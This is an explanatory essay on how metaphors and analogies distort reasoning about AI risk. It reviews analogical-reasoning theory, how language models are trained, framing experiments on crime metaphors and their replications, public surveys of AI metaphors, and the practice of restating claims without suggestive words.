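# How metaphors mislead reasoning about AI risk

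## Metaphor, analogy and the way AI models are made

People often compare artificial intelligence (AI) to more familiar things, such as computer programs, pupils, animals or the evolution of species. These comparisons are prominent in discussions of AI risk, the possibility that AI systems will cause serious harm. Part of that risk is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims or shows dispositions that its developers did not intend. Researchers cannot yet reliably determine a system's aims by examining its internal workings, so both experts and the public use comparisons to predict what aims future systems will have and how they will fail. Some of these comparisons hold up, but others lead people to conclusions that the facts do not support, sometimes too alarming and sometimes too reassuring.

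One example is the remark that AI "is only software, so engineers can fix the bugs". The first half is true, since an AI model is a set of files that runs on computers. The second half depends on a person having written each instruction, as in ordinary software, so that a person can find the faulty one and rewrite it. The speaker has not claimed that AI models are written this way, and has probably not noticed assuming it.

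### Thinking of one thing as another

A metaphor is a way of describing or thinking of one thing in terms of another, usually without stating which features carry over. An analogy is an explicit comparison from which someone concludes that two things, being alike in some ways, are probably alike in another. The familiar thing is the source and the less familiar thing is the target. In the remark about bugs, ordinary software is the source and the AI model is the target. The word "bug" on its own is a metaphor. When the speaker adds that engineers can fix it, the remark becomes an analogy as well, though an unfinished one, because the speaker doesn't say how the two are supposed to be alike.

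In *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson made the best-known case that metaphor is part of thought as well as language. They describe its essence as "understanding and experiencing one kind of thing in terms of another". In their main example, English speakers treat argument as war when they attack positions, defend claims, and win or lose. They ask the reader to imagine a culture that treats argument as a dance. Its members would argue differently and experience arguments differently, and an English-speaking visitor would probably not recognise the activity as arguing at all. Other metaphors are much plainer, such as "more is up", the pattern behind talk of rising prices, which Lakoff and Johnson discuss in a separate article.

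Some researchers dispute how much of this theory the evidence supports. Experiments are needed to show whether a metaphor changes what people conclude, since patterns of speech show only how they talk. But metaphors for AI are worth checking even on the weaker claim that a comparison can introduce a belief nobody has stated or defended.

The psychologist Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory (1983) gives an account of how that happens. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across two sets of things, whether or not the things themselves are alike. A wire does not look like a water pipe, but the voltage difference along it equals the current times a constant (the resistance), just as the pressure difference along a pipe equals the flow rate times a constant. A student who understands pipes can therefore use them to think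 about circuits.

On this theory, analogical thinking has three stages. A person first retrieves a source from memory. The person then maps the source onto the target by matching relations, preferring relations connected by causes or mathematical laws to isolated ones. If part of the matched system in the source has no counterpart in the target, the person projects it onto the target as a "candidate inference". Finally, the person checks that the inference is consistent with the mapping and does not contradict what they already know about the target. Most people who reason about AI know very little about it, so they have very little to check an inference against and can accept a false one.

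When people look for an analogy, they tend to recall cases that look like the current one and miss cases that work like it. Gentner describes a 2015 experiment by Trench and Minervino, who asked participants to make a persuasive case using an analogy. Each scenario had the same underlying structure as an episode in a popular film the participants had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the scenario also resembled the film on the surface, 70% of participants retrieved the film and used it, compared with 30% when it did not. This habit does little harm in ordinary life, where things that look alike often work alike, and people get better at retrieving cases by structure as they gain expertise in a field. The habit is less safe with a new kind of object. A chatbot writes fluent English and runs on a computer, so people first think of a person or a computer program, whether or not either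 one works as the chatbot does.

### When a comparison supports a conclusion

Gentner's theory is mainly about how people make analogies, while philosophers of science have asked when an analogy gives anyone a reason to believe its conclusion. Much of the later discussion starts from the philosopher Mary Hesse, who in 1966 proposed laying out an analogy as a table, with the source in one column and the target in the other. The features then fall into three groups: those the two are known to share (the positive analogy), those known to differ (the negative analogy), and those that hold in the source but are not yet known to hold or fail in the target (the neutral analogy). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* credits these terms to the economist John Maynard Keynes, writing in 1921. Anyone who predicts by analogy is guessing that a feature in the neutral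 group will turn out to be shared.

The encyclopedia illustrates the table with an argument that the philosopher Thomas Reid published in 1785. The other planets orbit the sun as the Earth does, several have moons, and all turn on an axis. Reid concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think that they too had inhabitants. *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* points out that sharing many properties does not by itself support the claim that two objects share a particular further one. The reasoner needs additional premises, so counting similarities is the wrong way to assess Reid's argument. The philosopher Peter Achinstein gave a deliberately absurd example. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of the same colour commonly gather in groups, but it does not follow that congruent line segments do.

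A similarity can even count against an analogy's conclusion. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, and in 1993 the scientist Christopher McKay noted that simple life might, by analogy, exist on Mars. Mars is very cold today, so it resembles Antarctica more than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But cold hinders life, and the Antarctic microbes survive in spite of it, so the analogy supports life on ancient Mars more strongly than life on Mars today.

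The strength of an analogy therefore depends on how the features within the source depend on each other. Hesse required a causal connection in the source between the shared features and the predicted one, which is too strict because it rules out every analogy in mathematics. In 2010, the philosopher Paul Bartha proposed two broader conditions. First, there must be a clear connection in the source, such as a cause or a proof, between the shared features and the predicted feature. Second, there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no known difference that would break it.

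A case from geometry shows how Bartha's conditions work. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area, and a mathematician might guess that of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. To judge this guess, the mathematician should look at why the first result is true rather than count the ways in which boxes resemble rectangles. One proof uses the fact that the average of two positive numbers a and b is never less than the square root of their product, and equals it only when a = b. The perimeter fixes the average of the two sides, so the area ab is largest when the sides are equal. This reasoning carries over to three dimensions because the same inequality holds for three numbers, with a cube root. If the box has sides a, b and c, applying the inequality to the face areas ab, bc and ca shows that the volume is at most (S/6)^(3/2),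 where S is the surface area, and that only the cube reaches this limit.

Not everyone thinks that a general test of this sort is possible. The philosopher of science John Norton argues that no formal scheme separates good analogies from bad ones, and that each inference depends on particular facts which somebody has to go and establish. His objection tells against any attempt to score analogies by formula. It leaves room for a list of questions that direct attention to the facts that matter, and Hesse's and Bartha's work yields four:

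1. What is true of the source?
2. Why is it true there?
3. Is that reason present in the target?
4. What known differences count against the conclusion?

Sound and water waves make a good test case, because the physics is settled and the comparison is very old. In *On Architecture*, Vitruvius likened the voice to the circles that spread when a stone drops into smooth water, and observed that when an obstacle stops the first waves, they flow back and break up the ones behind. Suppose someone uses the comparison to predict echoes. Water waves do bounce off a cliff (question one). They bounce because each patch of water pushes on the next, so that energy travels while the water itself hardly moves on, and a rigid barrier sends the energy back (question two). Air carries energy in the same way, since a compressed region pushes on its neighbour (question three). The textbook chapter *Waves* explains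 that sound consists of compression along the direction of travel, whereas the surface of water changes shape without compression. Vitruvius also noted that the circles in water spread only horizontally, while the voice rises as well. Neither difference stops the waves from bouncing (question four), and the prediction is correct.

Suppose someone uses the same comparison to predict that low notes travel faster than high ones. In deep water, long waves travel faster than short ones. By the rule of thumb in *Waves*, a wave one metre long moves at about one metre per second and a wave nine metres long at about three. Low notes have longer wavelengths than high notes, so by analogy a distant listener should hear the double basses before the flutes. The prediction runs into trouble on question one, because in shallow water waves of every length travel at the same speed. It fails on questions two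 and three, because the two kinds of wave work differently. Surface waves depend on gravity, which pulls the raised water back down, and in deep water that makes their speed vary with their length. Sound depends on the springiness of air, and at 20 °C it travels at about 343 metres per second for practically every pitch. The comparison correctly predicted echoes but is wrong about speed, so it makes little sense to call an analogy good or bad overall, and the four questions have to be asked of each conclusion separately.

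### How developers make a model

Questions three and four require some knowledge of the target. In most current arguments about AI risk, the target is a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces text. A neural network is a long calculation, mostly multiplication and addition, that turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, and large models have many billions of them. Programmers write the code that carries out the calculation, but they do not choose the weights. The weights start as random values, and a process called training automatically adjusts them so that the network's outputs score better on some measure.

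The standard method is gradient descent. Developers first define a loss, a number that is low when the outputs are good. For each weight, a computer then works out how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight were slightly larger. This slope is the gradient, and the update moves every weight a little way downhill:

new weight = old weight − η × slope of the loss for that weight

The learning rate, η (eta), sets the size of the step. The computer repeats the update many times on different batches of data. No one ever needs to know what a particular weight contributes.

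In pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, the network learns to predict the next word or piece of a word in an enormous collection of text. Suppose a passage reads "The capital of France is Paris", and after "is" the network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2. The usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, about 1.61. An update that raises the probability to 0.25 lowers the loss to about 1.39. The network uses the same weights to predict every other passage, so the changes that last tend to be those that improve prediction across many texts. Grammar, facts and habits of reasoning all improve prediction, and the network learns a good deal of each. At this stage it will continue almost any kind of document. If the input is a question, the continuation may be an answer or more questions, as on an exam paper.

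Fine-tuning further adjusts the pretrained weights using a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples, often conversations in which an assistant replies helpfully. Developers usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own outputs and a scoring process gives each one a number, called the reward. The reward may come from a second network that imitates people's preferences, or from a program that checks whether code passes its tests. Training then makes the model more or less likely to repeat the behaviour, by an amount that depends on the reward.

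Earlier researchers tried to write the behaviour of AI systems directly. They built expert systems out of explicit rules, which worked where people could state their knowledge as rules. LaCroix and Bengio (2020), in *Learning from Learning Machines*, point out that people cannot do this for much of what they know, such as how to recognise a face or what makes a translation sound natural. They also cite a mathematical result showing that each neural network in a simple class is equivalent to a set of linear rules. Someone could in principle write these rules out, but their number grows exponentially as the network gains layers. The result does not exactly cover language models, which contain smoother operations, but nobody has found a short set of rules that reproduces one.

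Developers influence a model's behaviour by choosing the data, the loss and the scoring process, and by writing plain-language instructions that the model receives as part of its input. All of these act indirectly, through the weights. Developers mostly have to run tests to find out how a model behaves on cases unlike those in its training, which researchers call its generalization.

### When a metaphor distorts an argument

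A metaphor distorts an argument when a step that the conclusion needs is supported only by the comparison. It is harmless when every such step has other support, as when a lecturer says that a model has "devoured a library" and then gives the size of its training data. One way to tell the cases apart is to taboo the suggestive word, which means restating the claim without it and seeing whether the claim still holds. The remark about bugs becomes "The model sometimes behaves badly, and engineers can find the written instruction responsible and change it." The second clause is plainly false, because the model's weights contain no written instructions. Engineers may well be able to correct the behaviour in other ways, such as further training, but the case for optimism then has to rest on evidence about how well those methods work.

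Alarming comparisons have to meet the same standard. Someone who calls a model an alien mind may conclude that it will be indifferent to humans. The word "alien" is not itself a reason to expect indifference from a network that developers pretrained on human writing and then adjusted to be helpful. There may be such a reason, but the argument needs to include it.

Specialists can make this kind of error too. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought of atoms as resonating like tuning forks, so they searched the lines in the spectrum of light for the frequency patterns of a harmonic oscillator. Quantum theory later gave an entirely different explanation of the lines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the comparison had both guided and limited their research. Even a carefully presented analogy can omit an important difference. LaCroix and Bengio argue that because networks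 that learn from examples outperform systems of explicit rules, companies may also behave better under broad principles than under detailed regulations. They tabulate the similarities and call the argument strong, but acknowledge that they have not listed any differences. One difference bears directly on their conclusion. A training procedure scores a network on a vast number of cases and adjusts its weights accordingly, whereas a regulator sees only a small part of what a company does and cannot adjust its inner workings.

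A comparison can still be a reasonable place to start when there is little else to go on. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including the colour of its light, its crooked path and its sulphurous smell. Pointed metal attracted the fluid, and he thought it probable that it would attract lightning too. He knew of no cause linking the twelve properties to this one, so the comparison was his only support, and he proposed an experiment to test the idea.

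## Whether metaphors change what people conclude

To test whether a metaphor changes people's conclusions, researchers randomly assign people to two groups and give both the same facts in different words. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording caused the difference, which psychologists call a framing effect. The best-known experiments are about crime, and attempts to repeat or adapt them have had mixed results. A smaller body of work now deals with AI.

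### One word in a report about crime

In *Metaphors We Think With*, the psychologists Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave readers a short report about crime in the fictional city of Addison. For half the readers it opened with "Crime is a beast ravaging the city of Addison", and for the other half "virus" replaced "beast". The rest of the report was the same for everyone. It described a city that had been "in good shape" five years earlier, but whose "defense systems have weakened" and which now had more than 55,000 criminal incidents a year.

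To find out what each word might suggest, they also asked 28 other people how a city should deal with a real virus or a real wild beast. People who imagined the virus wanted to trace its source, stop it from spreading and teach residents better hygiene. People who imagined the beast wanted to hunt it down and kill or cage it. If readers carry these remedies over to crime, those who see "virus" should favour social reform, such as better schools and more jobs, and those who see "beast" should favour enforcement through police and prisons. Among the 253 readers who proposed their own solutions, 71% of those who saw "beast" mainly proposed enforcement, compared with 54% of those who saw "virus".

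These readers had to think of measures themselves, so the metaphor might have affected only what came to mind first. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, therefore gave people a list of four or five measures. Seeing the alternatives did not remove the effect. Across three experiments with 939 participants, 42% of "beast" readers ranked an enforcement measure best, compared with 31% of "virus" readers. The contents of the list mattered more than the metaphor, however. In one experiment 19% of all readers put an enforcement measure first, and in another 76% did, partly because the list in the latter included neighbourhood watch programmes, which the researchers counted as enforcement. The overall percentages are therefore a poor guide to public opinion. The informative figure is the gap between the two groups, which was between 10 and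 13 points in each experiment.

The position of the metaphor seems to matter. In one of the 2011 experiments, readers chose which of four aspects of Addison to investigate further. When the metaphor came in the first sentence, 40% of "beast" readers and 22% of "virus" readers chose the police or the prisons. When the same sentence came at the end, the figures were 31% and 36%, a difference small enough to be chance. If the word merely called up related ideas, it should have had more effect at the end, where it was fresher in memory. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that an early metaphor shapes how people interpret what follows. For example, a city's weakened "defense systems" suggest something different when the threat is a predator than when it is an infection.

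In a further experiment, people gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report that contained neither word. The two groups proposed enforcement about equally often (64% and 65%), so having beasts in mind was not enough to change people's views of crime. If the same holds for AI, a comparison that introduces the subject, such as "AI is only software", should influence people more than the same comparison at the end of an explanation. But the evidence on the effect of position comes from only two experiments, each with fewer than 200 people.

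Few readers thought the metaphor had influenced them. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked people in one of the 2013 experiments to copy out the part of the report that had influenced them most, 3% included the metaphor. In 2011, most had pointed to the crime statistics, which were identical in both versions. The later experiments also asked readers to fill in the missing word in "Crime is a ... ravaging the city of Addison". Just under half could supply the word or a closely related one. Those who could not were no less affected, with 56% choosing a measure that matched their metaphor, compared with 54% of those who remembered it. Readers who forgot the word may still have noticed it at the time, but the result suggests that people are poor judges of whether a metaphor has swayed them, presumably including those who feel sure that a comparison is only a figure of speech.

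### Attempts to repeat the result

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, ran four experiments with the Addison report and found no effect of the metaphor in any of them. They added a third version that simply called crime a "problem". They also suspected that other metaphors in the text, such as "defense systems have weakened", might be influencing readers, so half the readers saw a text without them. Neither change revealed an effect. In the largest experiment, with 1,026 Americans, readers' top two measures included an average of 1.10 enforcement measures when crime was called a "problem", 1.05 when it was called a "beast" and 1.09 when it was called a "virus".

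The first two experiments, one Dutch and one American, also recorded people's preferences before they read anything. Reading about a crime wave raised support for enforcement whichever version people saw, from 1.16 to 1.44 among the Dutch and from 0.75 to 1.15 among the Americans. Steen and colleagues acknowledged that their first three experiments, with about 250 people each, had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting a small effect. They designed the fourth to be large enough to detect one.

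The dispute then centred on whether neighbourhood watch programmes count as enforcement. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* that people no longer saw them that way. On a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), 35 people had rated the programmes 59 on average for the earlier study, but 242 people rated them 37 on average in 2014. The researchers combined part of Steen and colleagues' largest experiment with a new sample of their own, for a total of 876 readers. With the programmes classed as enforcement, as before, "virus" readers appeared more inclined to enforcement than "beast" readers, the reverse of the original finding. With the programmes reclassed as reform, 34.0% of "beast" readers and 29.6% of "virus" readers chose enforcement.

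A gap of that size is weak evidence by itself. In a simple comparison of two groups this large, chance would produce a difference at least as big about one time in six. The gap was statistically significant (a probability below one in 20) only in a model that adjusted for readers' sex, age and politics. The raw choices are more convincing, because 32% of "virus" readers picked neighbourhood watches and only 20% of "beast" readers did. So the metaphor probably changed some people's answers, but whether the change fits the theory depends on how researchers classify one ambiguous option.

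Thibodeau and Boroditsky also ran a test that avoided this problem. They offered 521 new readers two options, more street patrols or better education, and 61.0% of "beast" readers chose patrols compared with 53.4% of "virus" readers, a difference that was barely statistically significant. In 2011 they had stressed that the metaphor's effect was larger than the difference of opinion between Republicans and Democrats. But in the 2015 data the metaphor moved answers by 5 to 7 points, while Republicans were 10 to 20 points more likely than other people to choose enforcement.

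They also objected to treating "problem" as a neutral word. People rated how severe each phrase made crime seem on a scale of 0 to 100. "Crime is a problem" scored 58, while the "beast" and "virus" versions both scored close to 80. "Horrific problem" was about as severe as the metaphors but sounded much more conventional. Replacing a metaphor with "problem" therefore also makes crime seem less severe, so a comparison with "problem" cannot cleanly show which of the two metaphors influenced people. The objection is fair, though it does not explain why "beast" and "virus" readers gave such similar answers in Steen and colleagues' experiments. It also applies to tabooing a word. A claim about AI may become less persuasive when restated plainly because the plain version sounds milder, even if the argument is as good as before.

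Two later studies left the question largely unresolved. Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, gave a translation of the original report to 115 students and graduates, who proposed their own measures. About a quarter of the answers combined reform and enforcement equally. When the researchers excluded these mixed answers, "beast" readers favoured enforcement significantly more often, but only on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. When they included the mixed answers, as the 2011 study had done, the difference was no longer significant. They call this a successful replication, but it supports the original finding only slightly.

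*Does the COVID-19 war metaphor influence reasoning?* (Panzeri, Di Paola and Domaneschi, 2021) tested the common worry that describing the pandemic as a war would make people more accepting of authoritarian measures. In Italy in June 2020, 202 people read six short texts, either in neutral language or with four to six war expressions in each. After each text, they chose the three statements they agreed with most from a list of six, half of which fitted a wartime outlook, such as suspending personal liberties for a while. The war group chose an average of 3.37 wartime statements out of a possible 18, and the neutral group chose 3.04, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

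Within the war group, people further to the right chose more wartime options, and so did people who relied more on social media and independent news channels. Panzeri and colleagues suggest that the metaphor works on some people and not on others, but they describe this part of the study as exploratory. It also seems to conflict with the American findings, in which the crime metaphors swayed Republicans less than other people. The two results could both be right if metaphors have less effect on people who already have a firm opinion on the subject, as Thibodeau and Boroditsky suggested about Republicans and crime, but neither study tested this directly.

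### How large the effect is

A result that appears in some experiments and disappears in others may reflect a real but small effect. A meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, gives a better estimate than any one of them. Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019), in *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, combined 91 studies with 34,783 participants. Each study compared a metaphorical message about politics with a non-metaphorical one. (Burgers was also one of the authors of the 2014 crime experiments.)

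Overall, the effect size, d, was 0.11. This is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who read the metaphor would lean further in its direction about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if the metaphor had no effect. By convention, researchers call a d of about 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

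The 2013 crime result, 42% against 31%, corresponds to an effect size (d) of roughly 0.25. That is larger than the average in the meta-analysis, but it compares two metaphors that shift readers in opposite directions. If each accounted for half of the difference, its effect alone would be close to the average.

The average also combines two kinds of study with very different effects. In 55 studies, the researchers changed particular words, for example by describing the euro crisis with expressions such as "under fire" and "casualties", and the effect was very small (d = 0.04). The other 36 used what Brugman and colleagues call metaphorical concepts, in which a comparison organises the whole message whether or not its words are metaphorical. For instance, a news story can treat an election as a game by concentrating on who is ahead in the polls. These messages had a larger effect (d = 0.22).

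A worked-out comparison may persuade better than a single word, but part of the larger effect may come from what readers learned rather than from the metaphor, because a story about the polls contains different information from a story about policies. The distinction matters for AI because people often use a metaphor and tell a story together. Someone who calls an AI system a genie usually goes on to describe a wish that goes wrong, and that story may persuade people for reasons that have little to do with the word "genie".

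Metaphors had more effect on beliefs, such as who is to blame or how serious a threat is (d = 0.29), than on attitudes, such as which policy people favour (d = 0.10). Predictions about what AI systems will want are beliefs, so the larger figure is more relevant. It comes from only 23 studies, with a plausible range of 0.12 to 0.46. The ten studies of people's intentions showed no reliable effect, and no study measured political behaviour. Among messages that used metaphorical concepts, those about science and education had about half the effect of those on other topics (0.11 against 0.23). AI is partly a scientific topic, but the meta-analysis gives no separate figure for new technologies.

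Even these modest estimates may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. Brugman and colleagues checked for this bias and found in two statistical tests that smaller studies tended to report larger effects, as one would expect if small studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. Using a third method, they estimated that only one study was missing, which left the average unchanged. The average effect was 0.13 in journal articles and 0.05 in dissertations, conference papers and books, though this difference was not quite significant. They also found no sign that researchers had adjusted their analyses until a significant result appeared. Brugman and colleagues concluded that publication bias may have inflated their figures somewhat.

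The meta-analysis also excluded every experiment that lacked a non-metaphorical version, and it gives the 2011 crime study as an example. Its average therefore omits the most famous positive result but includes Steen and colleagues' four experiments, which had the "problem" version. The exclusion follows from the question the meta-analysis set out to answer, which was whether a metaphor persuades people more than plain language does. An experiment that compares "beast" with "virus" instead tests whether it matters which metaphor people hear. Nearly everyone in debates about AI uses some comparison, so this second question is often the practical one, and the meta-analysis does not address it.

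### Metaphors for AI

Researchers have mostly recorded which metaphors people use for AI. For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked about 1,000 Americans a month to complete the sentence "AI is like ..." between May 2023 and August 2024, with some months missing. The sample resembled the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and education. The researchers removed answers that seemed to come from ChatGPT, leaving 11,790 metaphors. They used software to group metaphors with similar meanings, then merged the groups by hand into 20 types.

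The most common metaphors were a tool (10%), a brain (10%) and a search engine (9%), followed by an assistant, a robot and a computer. Some comparisons used in arguments about AI risk also appeared, but less often. About 4% of people described a child that learns, 4% a genie or similar being, and 2% an animal, sometimes a dog that learns tricks through rewards. None of the 20 types was a single-minded maximizer or the evolution of species, two comparisons that specialists use often. A survey of the public is therefore weak evidence about which metaphors guide experts.

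Cheng and colleagues also scored the metaphors automatically for human-likeness, warmth and competence. They counted a metaphor as human-like if a language model estimated that "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". "AI is a teacher" counts, for example, because "He is a teacher" is more likely than "It is a teacher". Over the period, human-like metaphors became 34% more common. The average warmth score, based on how close each metaphor was in meaning to words such as "friendly", rose by 41%, while the competence score fell by 8%. More people compared AI to a friend, a teacher or an assistant, and fewer compared it to a computer or a search engine.

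These scores measure wording, and people can use human words without believing that AI has a mind. Someone who compares AI to an assistant may only mean that it does chores. Chatbots also changed and spread during those months, so the trend may reflect different products, or more use of the same products, rather than a change in how people think about the same thing.

The metaphors were related to people's trust in AI. Age, gender, ethnicity, use of AI and the date of the survey accounted for 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the metaphors and their scores raised this to 21%. People who called AI a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and those who called it a thief tended to trust it less. But nobody assigned the metaphors at random, so a person may distrust AI because they think of it as a thief, or may call it a thief because they already distrust it. An illustrator who has lost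 work to image generators might both distrust AI and call it a thief because of that loss. The survey shows that metaphors are a useful sign of attitudes, but not whether changing someone's metaphor would change their trust.

An experiment in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) comes closer to answering that. It studied a common and easily missed metaphor, making an AI system the subject of an active verb. A hospital could report that doctors saved lives by using an AI tool, or that the AI tool saved lives by helping doctors. The facts are the same, but the second sentence presents the tool as the one acting. Earlier experiments had found that such wording affects blame. Readers held a woman more responsible for a fire when "she toppled the candle" than when "the candle toppled", although in both versions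 she had been reaching across the table.

In the new experiment, 122 students read about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose dangerous health advice put many patients in hospital. One version described the model as an agent and the other as an instrument the company used. The students then rated how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were, and reported their own experience with AI. On average, they blamed the company most in both versions, and the average ratings did not differ between versions.

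Petersen and Almor argued that averages were misleading here, since many students gave extreme or middling scores such as 0, 50 and 100. They used a model suited to such data and found that the effect depended on students' experience of AI. The agent wording led students with little experience to blame the AI more, but more experienced students did not show this increase. The researchers suggest that experience protects people because they already have some idea of how AI works and so have less need to imagine it as a person.

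The ratings of the company complicate that explanation. Students who read the agent version blamed the company less, and this effect was stronger among the more experienced students. If experience protected people from the wording in general, it should have weakened both effects. The sample was also small, and "experienced" is relative, since half of the students rated their own experience at 10 or less on a scale from 1 to 100. Because the researchers could not assign experience at random, more experienced students may have differed in other ways, such as general interest in technology. The experiment is reasonable evidence that wording can shift blame between an AI system and its maker, but much weaker evidence that knowledge prevents this.

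### Experts and long exposure

None of these experiments tested people who build or study AI systems. Brugman and colleagues could not check whether political knowledge changes the effect of political metaphors, because too few studies had measured it. Steen and colleagues cite some framing studies that found larger effects on people who know little about politics and others that found larger effects on people who know more. The nearest comparison for AI is a pair of robot studies by Kopp and colleagues, which Petersen and Almor describe. Factory workers saw a robot as more human when they read that "Paul" was waiting patiently during the lunch break than when they read that "UR-5" was in idle mode, but technology students did not. Experience with robots might explain the difference, but the two studies also used different methods.

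Experts may be harder to sway with a single word because they know more about the subject and often have settled opinions. But a metaphor could shape those opinions over a career. A researcher who learned to think of training as teaching, or of a model as a maximizer, may have built years of work on the comparison and may interpret new results to fit it. This is a plausible guess, but experiments that change one word in a paragraph cannot test it.

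The claim that metaphors have misled professionals mostly rests on individual cases. Thibodeau and Boroditsky quote the economist Paul Krugman, who argued in 2010 that politicians supported short-term measures because they spoke of "jump-starting" the US economy, as if it were a stalled car. Their 2011 paper also retells the criminologist George Kelling's argument about police hunting a serial rapist. The officers kept information from the public so they could set traps, and Kelling blamed their image of themselves as hunters for attacks that a warning might have prevented. Neither case shows what the politicians or the police would have done without the metaphor, though both critics may be right. The politicians may have wanted a cheap measure anyway, and the police may have had tactical reasons for secrecy.

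The other large gap in the evidence is the effect of long exposure. People in the crime experiments spent about five minutes on the task, whereas those who follow AI may hear the same comparison for years. The meta-analysis doesn't fill this gap, because when a study showed people a message several times, Brugman and colleagues counted only the first exposure. One of the 2011 findings suggests how a small effect might grow. "Beast" readers were more inclined to seek information about police and prisons, and what they found could have strengthened the view they started with. Thibodeau and Boroditsky proposed this as a possibility but did not follow readers to check. Repetition could also have little effect if people hear competing metaphors that cancel each other out.

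Long exposure also makes experiments harder to interpret. By June 2020, Italians had heard politicians describe the pandemic as a war for months, so even the group that read neutral texts knew the metaphor well. Reading a few more war expressions might have changed nothing because the metaphor has no influence, or because it had already influenced both groups. The same problem would affect a study of AI researchers, since few of them can have avoided the standard comparisons.

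A more basic limitation is that most of these experiments measure influence rather than error. A reader who prefers more police after seeing "beast" has not made a mistake, because there is no agreed answer to how Addison should reduce crime. Showing that a metaphor misleads people requires a question with a known answer. Some questions about electric circuits qualify, and Thibodeau and Boroditsky mention an older finding that people reason differently about circuits depending on whether they picture flowing water or a moving crowd. Researchers could run a similar test for AI by describing the same training procedure to two groups of specialists, as teaching to one and as the adjustment of weights to the other, and asking both to predict how the resulting model behaved in tests already run. The description that led to more wrong predictions would be the worse one.

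## Everyday words used as technical terms

Many metaphors in AI research no longer look like metaphors because researchers have turned them into technical terms. A model "learns" from data, applies "attention" to parts of a text and "hallucinates" when it generates made-up information. Each word has a technical meaning that specialists can usually state. But it also keeps its everyday meaning, so people can draw conclusions that follow only from the everyday meaning without defending them.

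### A program called UNDERSTAND

The computer scientist Drew McDermott described the problem in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). AI researchers at the time gave parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL, which McDermott called "wishful mnemonics". He accepted naming a part after its purpose in ordinary programming, where a programmer who calls a routine SORT knows what sorting is and can check that the list comes out in order. But nobody in 1976 knew how to make a program understand a sentence, so a researcher who used the name UNDERSTAND was describing what he hoped the program would do. Anyone who then credited the program with understanding was assuming what still had to be shown. McDermott wrote that a researcher who uses such a name "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself".

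His remedy was to give the routine an arbitrary label, such as G0034, and see whether the researcher could still convince anyone that G0034 implemented part of understanding. Alternatively, the researcher could name the routine after what it does, such as NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER for one that finds where paths cross in a network of linked items. Others could then see and dispute the researcher's theory that finding such crossings amounts to understanding.

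*Truly Part of You*, an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, works through one of McDermott's examples. A program might store the fact that happiness is a state of mind as IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND), and so seem to know about emotions. Replacing the second term with an arbitrary label gives IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which McDermott thought "looks much more dubious". Yudkowsky replaces the other words too, which gives G1071(G1072, G1073), and nobody could tell whether that was about happiness, apples or hamburgers. The program works the same way with any of these names, so its apparent knowledge of happiness came from the reader.

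Researchers still use names like these. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out that they also name tests after the skills they hope to measure. When a system scores well, newspapers print headlines such as "Computers are getting better than humans at reading", although the system has beaten people only on one set of questions.

McDermott's test needs some adapting for today's language models. Nobody writes or names a model's weights, so there is no routine called UNDERSTAND to relabel. People apply suggestive words to the training process ("learning"), the model's behaviour ("deception") or the whole system ("agent"), so the words to replace are in arguments about the model rather than in its code.

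### Restating a claim without the word

Yudkowsky recommends tabooing an ambiguous word, which means saying what you mean without using it. The name comes from a party game in which a player must get a partner to guess a word such as "baseball" without saying "bat" or "pitch". In his main example, Albert thinks that a tree falling in an empty forest makes a sound, and Barry thinks it does not. If neither may say "sound", Albert says that the tree makes the air vibrate and Barry says that nobody has the experience of hearing it, so they do not actually disagree. The method can also reveal a disagreement hidden by a shared word, as when several people predict "artificial intelligence" within thirty years but have different machines in mind. Synonyms are also banned, because changing "the model wants power" to "the model desires power" does not clarify the claim.

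In *Dreams of AI Design*, Yudkowsky criticises people who design an AI by drawing arrows between boxes with impressive labels. Aristotle thought that the brain makes humans contemplative by cooling the blood, so someone who believed him might try to build a contemplative computer by cooling it. This design explains nothing, because the only way to predict what a "contemplative" machine would do is to imagine being contemplative oneself.

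For a chess program, "make good moves" is no more a design than "be contemplative", but a search tree is a design. The program lists its possible moves, the opponent's replies to each, and so on, then picks the move that leaves it best off against the strongest replies. Someone who had never met another person could work out the program's moves from that description. Yudkowsky advises asking anyone with an AI design to explain it "without pointing to humans as an example".

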